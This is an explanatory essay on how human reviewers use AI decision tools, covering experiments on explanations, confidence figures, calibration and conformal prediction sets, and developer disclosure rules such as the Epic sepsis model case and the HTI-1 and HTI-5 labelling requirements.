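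Eleven of the 16 found the explanations meaningful and useful, and five said they were more willing to act on the advice. But the explanations were phrases such as "reduction of overstaffing", which describe the intended effect of a change. A planner still has to check the staffing figures to see whether the change would have that effect.

Eye-tracking glasses showed that staff spent 65 per cent of their time looking at the shift plan when there were explanations, compared with 73 per cent when there were none. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations replaced checking. But the share may have fallen partly because the extra text took time to read, and the number of seconds spent on the plan did not reliably change. The researchers did not grade the suggestions as right or wrong, so we can't tell whether the staff should have accepted more of them or fewer.

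### A fairness chart in a parole task

A reviewer might distrust an AI more readily if she knew it was biased. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 Americans with no special training to grant or deny parole to candidates based on COMPAS data. Participants decided some cases alone, some with a simulated AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. The researchers generated the charts from random numbers and made half show high bias.

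People agreed with the recommendation 58.9 per cent of the time without the chart and 56.6 per cent with it, which is not a significant difference. They were right about 60 per cent of the time in all three conditions. The chart described the AI in general, so it gave them nothing to check in a particular candidate's record.

Daish and colleagues nevertheless claim that the charts made decisions fairer. For each participant, they measured the gap between accuracy on Black candidates and accuracy on white candidates, ignoring which was higher. The average gap was smallest with the chart. But participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and chance alone makes the average gap larger when it is measured over fewer decisions.

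A person who is right 60 per cent of the time for both races might easily get three of four candidates right in one group and two of four in the other, a gap of 25 points. The last column of the table shows the average gap that such unbiased people would have by chance.

| | Decisions per person | Measured gap | Expected gap with no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | about 27 points |
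| With AI | 16 | 16.7 points | about 19 points |
| With AI and chart | 32 | 11.1 points | about 14 points |

Most or all of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the difference in the number of decisions. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation before the study and found that the unequal numbers had no significant effect, but the calculation here gives good reason to doubt that finding. Repeating the study with the same number of decisions in each condition would settle the question.

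### From crowdworkers to caseworkers

Most of these participants were online workers or students doing short tasks with known answers. A caseworker has training, can phone people and may have to live with the consequences of a mistake. The experiment with bonuses suggests that higher stakes would make her check more carefully. A large caseload could make her check less carefully, because every check delays another family or claimant.

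Wrong outputs may also be rarer in a reviewer's work than in these experiments. The AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time in most of the maze experiments and 40 per cent of the time in the logic questions. If each check takes three minutes, a reviewer finds a mistake every 15 minutes on average when one output in five is wrong, but only every hour when one in 20 is wrong. After a morning without finding one, she may stop looking.

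The discouraging results probably carry over to other reviewers better than the encouraging ones. Explanations did not reliably improve clinicians' diagnoses or change how much advice shift planners accepted, and both groups are professionals. The success with mazes depended on a wall that anyone could see. A duplicated payroll entry is similarly easy to see, but a caseworker judging whether a child is in danger often has nothing so clear to check. She may not learn for months, if ever, whether she was right.

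Expertise could make some explanations easier to check. An experienced benefits officer may see at once that a recent change of job should not account for a large share of a score, whereas a crowdworker would have to guess. None of these experiments tested caseworkers with real files and explanations linked to the underlying records. An office could run such a trial by mixing old flags known to be wrong with others known to be right, and giving only some reviewers the links. It would have to count how many flags of each kind reviewers closed, since links that only made them more suspicious of the flags would increase both numbers.

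## Does it help to show how sure a system is and where it fails?

A reviewer who has no simple fact to check, such as a payroll entry, could still benefit from knowing which outputs to doubt. In several experiments, people followed an AI more often when it displayed high confidence. Their decisions improved only if the confidence figures were accurate and they had something more reliable than the AI's answer to use when its confidence was low.

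### The same risk from ten families or ten thousand

Suppose a tool estimates that two families each have a 30 per cent risk of having a child removed. The first estimate is based on 10,000 similar families, of whom 3,000 had a child removed. The second is based on ten families, of whom three did. Allowing for chance, the true rate is very probably between 29 and 31 per cent for the first family, but it could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent for the second.

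A call worker who has only these figures has little reason to treat the families differently. The number of families behind each figure matters once she has another estimate. If an experienced supervisor puts the risk for such families at 60 per cent, the worker should revise a figure based on ten families a lot and one based on 10,000 hardly at all.

The confidence figures in many tools do not show this difference. For a yes-or-no prediction, software often reports the probability of the more likely outcome, as Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) did with predictions of people's incomes in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Both families would then get the output "no removal, 70 per cent confidence", which restates the 30 per cent risk of removal. The worker would need the number of similar cases or a range to tell the families apart, though some of Allegheny's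 workers said they would read only the peak of an uncertainty curve.

### Calibrated overall, wrong for part-time workers

An office checks calibration by comparing the confidence it displayed with how often the outputs were right. Suppose the invented benefit office checks 1,000 flags, half shown with 90 per cent confidence and half with 70 per cent.

| Confidence shown | Right, all flags | Right, part-time workers | Right, everyone else |
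|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 450 of 500 (90%) | 75 of 100 (75%) | 375 of 400 (94%) |
| 70% | 350 of 500 (70%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 230 of 300 (77%) |

The figures are too high for part-time workers and too low for everyone else, but the two errors cancel out, so the figures are perfectly calibrated overall. This can happen if the model has no feature that distinguishes part-time workers, or if it learned from too few of them.

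The error can change the reviewer's decision. At the costs assumed for this office, she should close any flag with more than a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. Flags on part-time workers shown at 90 per cent confidence are wrong 25 per cent of the time, so she should close them. But the displayed confidence implies only a 10 per cent chance of error, which is a reason to uphold them.

The office could display separate figures for part-time workers, but it needs enough cases to calculate them. If a group had only 20 flags at 90 per cent confidence, and that figure was correct, four or more of the flags would still be wrong about one time in eight by chance.

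Calibration can also get worse over time. If the office measured it before employers began sending payroll files twice, the model would keep giving flags 90 per cent confidence while more and more of them were wrong.

### Better-placed trust, no better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested how people use well-calibrated confidence figures. They asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in American census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, made a prediction and then chose between their own answer and an AI's. The researchers also told some of them how many times in ten the AI was right about similar people. They deliberately included many cases in which the AI was unsure. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time, and the workers alone 65 per cent.

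Without the confidence figures, the workers followed the AI about equally often whether it was sure or not. When shown the figures, they switched to its answer more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent. This held even for workers who had to decide whether to rely on the AI before seeing its prediction. But the workers' final answers were no more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues think this is because the same cases were hard for both the workers and the AI. On average, the workers were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. If the AI is right 55 per cent of the time on hard cases and a worker is right 52 per cent of the time, she is right to doubt it, but replacing its answers with hers would mean three fewer correct answers in every 100. In the easy cases, the workers and the AI usually agreed already, so trusting it more changed little.

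Some workers also knew each person's marital status, which their version of the AI did not use, but this made no significant difference. Leaving marital status out had lowered the AI's accuracy in testing only from 84 to 83 per cent, so it probably added little to the other seven facts. An official with a phone number or a bank statement is much more likely to know something the model missed.

Each version of the experiment had only nine participants, so a small gain could easily have gone undetected. Another nine saw feature attributions instead of confidence figures, and they followed the AI about equally often at all confidence levels.

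### What overconfidence does to people

Few people notice when confidence figures are wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco with help from a simulated AI. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time for every group, but its average confidence was 60, 70 or 80 per cent, depending on the group. In the first experiment, 126 people received no feedback on their answers. In the second, another 126 were told whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and practised on ten photographs with feedback.

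| Average confidence | AI's advice adopted, no warning | Gain in accuracy, no warning | AI's advice adopted, with warning | Gain in accuracy, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 44.9% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | 58.8% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 46.1% | 8.0 points |

A ten-point error in either direction removed about 40 per cent of the benefit people got from having the AI. Without the warning, only 26 per cent of those with the overconfident AI realised that its figures were too high.

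Among people given the warning and feedback, 74 per cent realised that the AI was poorly calibrated. This group followed wrong advice less often but also rejected more of the right advice, so their accuracy did not improve significantly. They trusted the AI's predictions less than people using the well-calibrated version did, although both versions were right equally often.

The wording of the warning may have contributed to this. Its example was an AI that claims 90 per cent confidence but is right 70 per cent of the time, which is twice the real gap. A more useful warning might state the actual gap, for example that outputs shown at 80 per cent are right 70 per cent of the time. An office that knows the gap could instead correct the figure on the screen, and Li and colleagues also regard better calibration as the real solution.

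In this experiment, calibration meant only that the AI's average confidence matched its average accuracy. The AI did not have to be right more often on photographs where it showed 80 per cent confidence than on those where it showed 65 per cent. A reviewer needs the stricter kind of calibration because she has to decide which flags to doubt.

### Confident accusations of lying

People do not always follow an AI's judgment when it is highly confident. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether statements about surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines were true. A fictitious AI rated each statement from −50 (confident it was a lie) to +50 (confident it was true), and participants then gave their own rating on the same scale. The AI was right 89 per cent of the time for one group and 54 per cent for the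 other.

People moved an average of 19 points towards the truth when the AI judged a statement to be a lie, but only five points towards a lie when it judged a statement to be true. They moved further towards the truth when the AI was more confident that a statement was a lie. These figures don't show how many people changed their verdict, because someone who moves from −45 to −25 still thinks the statement is a lie.

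Some of the effect of confidence is arithmetic. A person who ignored the AI and always chose +10 would be 15 points away from a verdict of −5 but 55 points away from one of −45. The researchers had also assigned the confidence levels at random, so a very confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a less confident one. Ignoring the AI's confidence therefore did people no harm, although ignoring the verdicts of the more accurate AI did.

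The size of that harm is clearer. In a randomly chosen pair of one true and one false statement, the accurate AI rated the true one as more truthful 90 per cent of the time, but participants who had its help did so only 76 per cent of the time. With the inaccurate AI, the figures were 57 per cent for participants and 54 per cent for the AI, which is not a significant difference.

Loconte and colleagues suggest that people usually assume others are honest, dislike accusing anyone of lying and overestimate their own ability to detect lies. A benefits officer who upholds a flag may also be making an accusation, but she may have seen enough fraud to suspect dishonesty more readily. Reluctance to accuse is also sensible in some offices, because upholding a wrong flag does more harm than dismissing a correct one, but the study's participants didn't have to weigh such harms.

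People's confidence in their own answers also affects whether they accept a system's. Cohen and colleagues told students who were solving visual puzzles that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. Even after seeing the AI's answers, the students were right far less often than that. Each extra point of confidence in their own answer, on a scale of one to five, lowered the odds that they would adopt a conflicting answer from the AI by about 42 per cent.

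### Conformal prediction: a set instead of a percentage

Software can list every answer it can't reasonably rule out, instead of giving one answer and a percentage. Conformal prediction makes such lists so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate. Suppose the benefit office uses a model that estimates why declared and reported earnings differ. The possible causes are undeclared work, a duplicate payroll entry, a late payment and a mix-up between two people. The office wants the true cause to be on the list at least 80 per cent of the time.

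1. It takes nine past claims whose true cause it knows and which the model did not learn from.
2. It gives each claim a score of 1 minus the probability that the model had assigned to the true cause. A high score means that the model had given the truth little chance.
3. It sorts the scores: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. It adds one to the number of claims, multiplies by 0.80 and gets 8, so the eighth-smallest score, 0.75, becomes the threshold.
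4. For a new claim, it lists every cause with a score of 0.75 or less. In other words, the model must have given the cause a probability of at least 0.25.

For *n* past cases and a tolerated error rate *α*, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

| | Undeclared work | Duplicate entry | Late payment | Mix-up | List shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First new claim | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Undeclared work |
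| Second new claim | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.06 | Undeclared work, duplicate entry |

The second list would prompt the reviewer to look for a duplicate entry, which a single best guess would not.

The method works because nothing distinguishes the new claim from the nine old ones. If we rank all ten scores, the new claim is equally likely to be in any position. In eight of the ten positions, its score is no higher than the threshold, so its true cause is on the list. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though a poor model would produce longer lists.

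The 80 per cent is an average over new claims and over the choice of past claims. With only nine of them, the actual rate could easily be 70 or 90 per cent, so an office would use hundreds or thousands.

The 80 per cent figure is an average across claims and doesn't guarantee the same accuracy for every kind of claim. Lists could contain the true cause for 85 per cent of 900 simple claims but only 35 per cent of 100 complicated ones, and the average would still be 80 per cent. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, warn that the guarantee may not hold for subgroups, including the cases that get long lists. It can also fail if new claims differ from the old ones, for instance because a payroll fault has since appeared. And if officials recorded the wrong cause for past claims, the guarantee applies to the cause officials would record,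 which may not be the true one.

For a simple flag there are only two possible answers, right and wrong. A list with both just means "don't know".

### Do such lists help people choose?

Cresswell and colleagues gave each of 450 people one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. Some had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw conformal lists of varying length. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often. People with conformal lists were the most accurate in all three tasks. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.4 per cent for people who always saw three answers.

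The model's lists helped people most when a list contained a single answer. But the model alone was right about 67 per cent of emotions, and it also classified names more accurately than the people it assisted. The model did badly on some objects, such as bandages and batteries, and people with its lists tended to do worse on these than people without help.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared lists of possible labels with the model's top answers and their percentages in a study of 600 participants. For ordinary images, the lists were no better and sometimes worse. They helped somewhat when the researchers had distorted the images with effects such as blur, snow or frost, which made the percentages unreliable. The method chose from 1,000 possible labels and sometimes produced lists too long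 to use. For 1,179 of 25,000 undistorted images, the list had more than 100 labels.

The best way for a reviewer to use a list is also not fully defined, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. If a flag has a calibrated 75 per cent chance of being right, the benefit office can decide whether to uphold it by considering how serious it would be to uphold a wrong flag or dismiss a correct one. A list with two causes does not show how likely each one is.

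One solution is to make people choose from the system's list of likely answers. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted images into 16 categories. People alone were right 76.0 per cent of the time and the model 84.8 per cent. Those who had to choose from the list did better than those who could also pick another answer, across all the settings the researchers considered competitive. If a list contains the right answer 95 per cent of the time, choosing an answer outside it can be right in at most 5 per cent of cases, and people evidently could not tell which cases those were.

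Those people had only the image, which the model had too. If the list for the doubled wage contained only "undeclared work", a reviewer who could see both payroll entries would know it was wrong, but the rule would forbid her to say so. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, say a system causes harm when it leads someone to a wrong answer who would have been right alone. They offer a way to keep such harm below a chosen rate and find a trade-off between limiting harm and accuracy. When reviewers can see records that the model can't, it is probably safer to let them choose an answer outside the list.

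### Accuracy for similar people

A reviewer could also be told where a system tends to fail. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 Americans predicted whether people in California earned more than $80,000. A model was right about 32 of the 40 people they saw. One group worked without the model, another saw its predictions, and three more saw its predictions along with either its overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for "similar individuals".

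To produce the last figure, the researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to group people by whether the first model had been right about them. The screen then showed the first model's accuracy for the person's group, such as 82.5 per cent, next to its overall accuracy of 80 per cent. This resembles showing subgroup performance, except that software chose the groups and assigned each person to one.

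People without the model were right 78.0 per cent of the time, and those who saw only its predictions were right 79.0 per cent of the time. Those who also saw its overall accuracy did only slightly better, at 79.6 per cent. People who saw its confidence (82.5 per cent) or its accuracy for similar people (81.5 per cent) did significantly better than people without the model. Unlike the workers in the earlier income experiment, these participants were nearly as accurate as the model to begin with, so rejecting its answers reduced their accuracy less.

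The researchers chose the cases so that half of the model's mistakes came with a low confidence figure, which was a fair warning, and half with a misleadingly high one. The next table shows how much each display multiplied the odds that people followed the model, compared with people who saw only its predictions.

| Added to the prediction | Model right | Model wrong, low figure | Model wrong, high figure |
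|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.32 | 1.38 (not significant) | 1.31 (not significant) |
| Confidence | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

If people normally follow wrong predictions 80 per cent of the time, an odds multiplier of 0.61 reduces this to 71 per cent, and one of 2.79 raises it to 92 per cent. The figures therefore helped people reject wrong predictions that came with a warning, but made them more likely to accept those that came without one. Across all wrong predictions, neither display significantly changed how often people followed them. Most of the gain seems to have come from people accepting right predictions more often.

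Even if a system's confidence scores were well calibrated, some high-confidence outputs would still be wrong, and the high score would make a reviewer less likely to catch them.

Behzad and colleagues believe that participants judged when to trust the model slightly better when shown its accuracy for similar people than when shown its confidence, but the differences were not significant. The accuracy figure did not show what the similar people had in common, so participants could hardly learn from it where the model failed. Those who saw it rated their understanding of the model no higher than the other groups did.

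The second model identified the first model's mistakes correctly only 66 per cent of the time, in a test where guessing would achieve about 50 per cent. It had learned from cases used to train the first model, which was correct on about 90 per cent of those but only 80 per cent of new ones. An office could probably get better warnings by studying mistakes on new cases.

Daish and colleagues tested a much less specific fairness chart, which had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the AI. Matching each person to a relevant group may make such figures useful, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

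### When can a reviewer use a warning?

A reviewer can use a warning about a known failure condition only if she can tell that the condition applies to her case and she has another basis for deciding it.

| Warning | Can she recognise the case? | What else could she rely on? |
|---|---|---|
| A payroll file sent twice can double a wage | Yes, from two identical entries for one payday | A bank statement or payslip |
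| The model is less accurate for people under 27 | Yes, from the date of birth | Evidence about the claim itself, if the file has any |
| The model is less accurate when a clinic's data are old | Only if the screen shows the date | A call to the clinic |
| The model is less accurate in unusual cases | Often not | It depends on the case |

The same warning can lead to more mistakes or fewer, depending on what the reviewer relies on instead of the model. Suppose the warning covers 100 flags, of which the model gets 60 right. If the reviewer relies on an impression that is right 55 per cent of the time, she makes five more mistakes than if she had accepted every flag. If she can check payslips and is right 90 per cent of the time, she makes 30 fewer.

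Warnings also have to be narrow. A warning that applied to most flags would not help the reviewer decide where to spend her time. Software could display a warning only on the cases it applies to, such as claims with two identical payroll entries.

Reviewers also learn from experience where a system fails, and an update can make that knowledge obsolete. Zhang and colleagues, citing earlier work by Bansal and others, write that people may accept or reject recommendations at the wrong times after an update, even if the new version is more accurate overall. Suppose reviewers have learned to check flags on seasonal workers. The developer fixes that weakness, but the new version makes mistakes about people with two jobs. Until someone tells the reviewers, they will keep checking the seasonal workers and upholding wrong flags on people with two jobs.

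## What do developers tell the organisations that use their systems?

Developers usually test a new version of a system before releasing it, so they are often the first to learn where it fails. A reviewer works for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and normally hears of a weakness only if the developer tells her employer and her employer tells her. Reviewers may therefore keep checking seasonal workers after an update has fixed the system's weakness in handling their cases, even though the developer probably knows about the fix.

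Suppose a company tests a tool that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool misses 20 per cent of septic patients overall, but 40 per cent of those on dialysis. The engineers put both figures in their test report. If the company copies only the overall figure into the manual, the hospital never learns about the higher miss rate for dialysis patients. If the manual includes both, the hospital's AI committee may still approve the tool and file the manual without changing the screen that nurses see. Even if the screen links to the manual, a nurse who sees a low score for a dialysis patient will open it only if she already suspects a problem. The hospital could show the miss rate beside every dialysis patient's score so that she doesn't have to look for it, but only if the company has disclosed that figure.

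### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose patient-record software is used by many American hospitals, supplies a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic built the first version using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. In its documentation, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect.

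Hundreds of hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis prediction model when Wong and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and found an AUC of only 0.63. In the table, an alert is any score of 6 or higher, a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

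| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

Only 12 per cent of the alerts were for patients with sepsis, and the model missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases. The absence of an alert was also weak evidence that a patient did not have sepsis, since 5.4 per cent of patients without an alert had it, compared with 6.6 per cent of all patients. A nurse could use these figures at the bedside but could not work them out from an AUC. The figures also depend on the alert threshold and on how common sepsis is.

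The model added little to what clinicians noticed for themselves. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics in time, 7 per cent of all patients with sepsis.

Epic replied that hospitals should tune the model before using it, which the researchers had not done, and that hospital administrators could see its formula and inputs. Tuning the threshold changes how many alerts staff receive but not the AUC, which takes every threshold into account. Retraining the model on local patients could change the AUC. Michigan Medicine is a single health system, so other hospitals may have had better or worse results.

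Part of the problem was therefore that Epic's figures came from other hospitals' patients. Nobody could document how well the model worked in Michigan without testing it there.

Another weakness was the model's reliance on antibiotic orders. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, and the score then rises from 4 to 8, she may take the new score as a second opinion, although her own order raised it. A sentence on the screen could warn her of this. In 2022 Epic made the model less reliant on antibiotic orders, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients, as Casey Ross reported for the health news outlet STAT in *Epic Overhauls Popular Sepsis Algorithm Criticized for Faulty Alarms*.

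*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that Epic's original sepsis model did about as well as chance when only scores from before clinicians had ordered a blood culture were used.

### What developers have to disclose

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed a voluntary standard label, the model card, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). This short document describes a model's intended uses, training and test data, performance and limitations. It should report performance by group, and by combinations of characteristics such as age and sex.

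American hospitals gained a right to something similar in January 2025, under the HTI-1 rule. The rule set conditions for certified patient-record software, which more than 96 per cent of hospitals used, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2023). It covered predictive tools, which HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines as technology that learns relationships from training or example data and uses them to support decisions.

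The software developer had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each such tool it supplied. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who had built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, its known risks and limits, its training data, and how the developer had validated it and would monitor it. Developers could mark some attributes, such as results on outside data, as unavailable, so a complete label could still lack a figure that a hospital needed.

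The EU AI Act's Article 13 will require the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the accuracy a deployer can expect and the circumstances that may affect it. They must also describe the oversight measures that Article 14 requires and any known or foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. They need to report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". A provider could rely on that phrase to leave out the dialysis figure, but the omission would be hard to justify if the provider had tested the group and found twice as many misses.

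In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that labelling describe a device's inputs, performance and known limitations, and includes an example model card. But many decision-support tools built into patient records fall outside FDA review, as Nonalgorithmic points out.

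As passed, Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers of high-risk systems, in health care and other fields, to tell deployers about known or reasonably foreseeable limitations, the type of training data and how the developers had tested for discrimination. A developer that discovered its system had probably caused discrimination had 90 days to notify known deployers and the state's attorney general. That duty matters because a label written at the time of sale can't include faults discovered later.

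| Instrument | What deployers should learn about weaknesses | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Limitations and results by group | Voluntary |
| HTI-1 | Known risks, limits, validation and performance | Duty ends on 28 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, performance for specific groups | Duties postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
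| FDA draft guidance | Performance and known limitations | Recommendations, issued as a draft in January 2025 |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Foreseeable limitations and tests for discrimination | Postponed in 2025 to June 2026 while legislators argued over changes; deployers should check the current text |

### How much developers disclose in practice

Audits have found large gaps in what developers disclose, and hospitals do not always run their own tests to fill them. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, about 65 per cent of which used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61 per cent had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients, but only 44 per cent had tested for bias. The survey took place before developers had to supply source attributes,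 so it can't show whether the attributes helped.

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) examined the documents the FDA had published about 692 AI devices. Only 3.6 per cent of the documents reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6 per cent did not give their ages. A hospital with many elderly patients usually couldn't tell from these documents whether the developer had tested the device on elderly people.

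A medical device needs a CE mark before a company can sell it in the EU, but the mark has not guaranteed much public information about the device. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr and colleagues, 2024) scored the public documentation of a small sample of 14 CE-marked radiology products against a list of questions about matters such as training data and limitations. The products earned between 6.4 and 60.9 per cent of the available points, with a median of 29.1 per cent.

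*What's documented in AI?* (Liang and colleagues, 2024), the largest review of voluntary model cards, examined 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most often, and the limitations and evaluation sections were among those they most often left empty. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that developers reported considering performance in demographic subgroups for only 17 of 130 FDA-cleared devices.

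These audits cover public documents. A hospital may receive a fuller manual under a confidentiality agreement, and a developer may have measured something without publishing the figure. But hospitals' accounts suggest that many manuals have gaps too. When the California Department of Justice (2026) asked hospitals about the commercial decision tools they used, many said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They also said they generally had little insight into how vendors had built their models, often because vendors treated the information as proprietary.

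### Why the United States dropped its label

In December 2025, ONC, the office that certifies patient-record software, proposed abolishing the source attributes. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) relied partly on reports from software developers that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes. ONC said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one. When it introduced the attributes, it had forecast that better-informed hospitals would choose more sensitive sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now believed that such benefits were not appearing.

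Developers also complained that the rule applied to them but not to other companies selling similar AI. ONC acknowledged that it lacked the authority to treat them all alike. The complaint is reasonable, but it is as much a reason to extend the duty to the other companies as to end it.

The evidence that nobody used the attributes is weak. The developers who reported this had to pay to provide them. The attributes had been available for less than a year, which is too short to judge a ten-year forecast. Hospital committees that read a label before buying a tool have no particular reason to publish that they did. Nonalgorithmic reports that several commenters on the proposal argued that these committees, not bedside clinicians, were the label's real readers.

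ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association wanted to keep the decision-support requirements as they were. The California Department of Justice argued that ONC should improve the labels if providers found them hard to use. It cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90 per cent of more than 150 respondents called AI transparency important. The coalition had introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems.

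California's evidence is stronger on demand for information than on use of the labels. People can call transparency important without opening a model card, and the coalition's members had joined a group that promotes transparency. The state also began its inquiry in August 2022, more than two years before the labels became available, so some hospitals may have been describing the problem the labels were meant to solve. Settling the question would require data on how often hospital staff opened the labels and whether they rejected or adjusted any tools as a result.

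ONC published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. It had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed only 14. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) confirms that the rule still abolished all the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers to check which duties they still have under customer contracts, non-discrimination laws and any FDA requirements that apply.

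*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the government expects the rule to save $1.55 billion, or $108.1 million a year. This estimate covers all the changes, so it doesn't show how much the labels cost. ONC assumes that developers will invest the savings in new technology, so hospitals probably won't see lower prices. Some commenters feared that developers would start charging extra for functions they no longer had to provide.

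Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) notes that ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule. Until then, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes has to ask for them in its contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring them again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on such a clause, but a small rural hospital that depends on one supplier may have to accept the standard terms.

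A deployer can also discover a system's weaknesses by recording when its reviewers override it. In a trial of AI in Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, companies use software to assess requests for treatment. Nonalgorithmic cites figures from Texas, where the AI approved 62 per cent of requests and the share rose to 84 per cent after clinicians' review. If clinicians upheld all the AI's approvals, they also approved 22 of every 38 requests it had not. The figures don't show who was right, and clinicians may have seen documents the AI had not. But a deployer with such a record knows which decisions to examine, even if the developer has told it nothing.

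### When a subgroup is too small

Developers have better reasons than cost to be careful with subgroup figures. One is that a rate from a small sample is very uncertain, like the call worker's risk estimate from ten families. Suppose the 40 per cent miss rate for dialysis patients came from a test in which the tool missed four of only ten such patients. The developer can calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval to show how much chance could have affected the result. If the developer repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

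| Dialysis patients with sepsis in the test | Missed | Miss rate | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40% | 17% to 69% |
| 100 | 40 | 40% | 31% to 50% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 37% to 43% |

With ten patients, the interval includes the overall miss rate of 20 per cent, so the tool may work as well for dialysis patients as for everyone else, or it may miss most of them. With 100 patients, the developer can be fairly sure that the tool does worse for dialysis patients.

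A small sample can also hide a weakness. If the tool misses 40 per cent of septic dialysis patients in general, there is still about a one in six chance that it will miss two or fewer in a test of ten. The developer would then measure a miss rate of 20 per cent or lower, and might report that the tool works equally well for this group.

Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a developer tests 20 separate groups for which the tool works equally well, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing a difference. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 64 per cent. A hospital that received only the most striking result might warn its nurses about a weakness that doesn't exist.

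Even accurate figures are easy to misread. Suppose a tool detects 80 per cent of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of other patients, whatever their age. If 10 per cent of older patients have sepsis, 47 per cent of the alerts for that group will be right. If only 2 per cent of younger patients have it, 14 per cent of the alerts for them will be right. A nurse who concluded that the tool doesn't work for younger patients and ignored those alerts would miss every case it had detected in that group.

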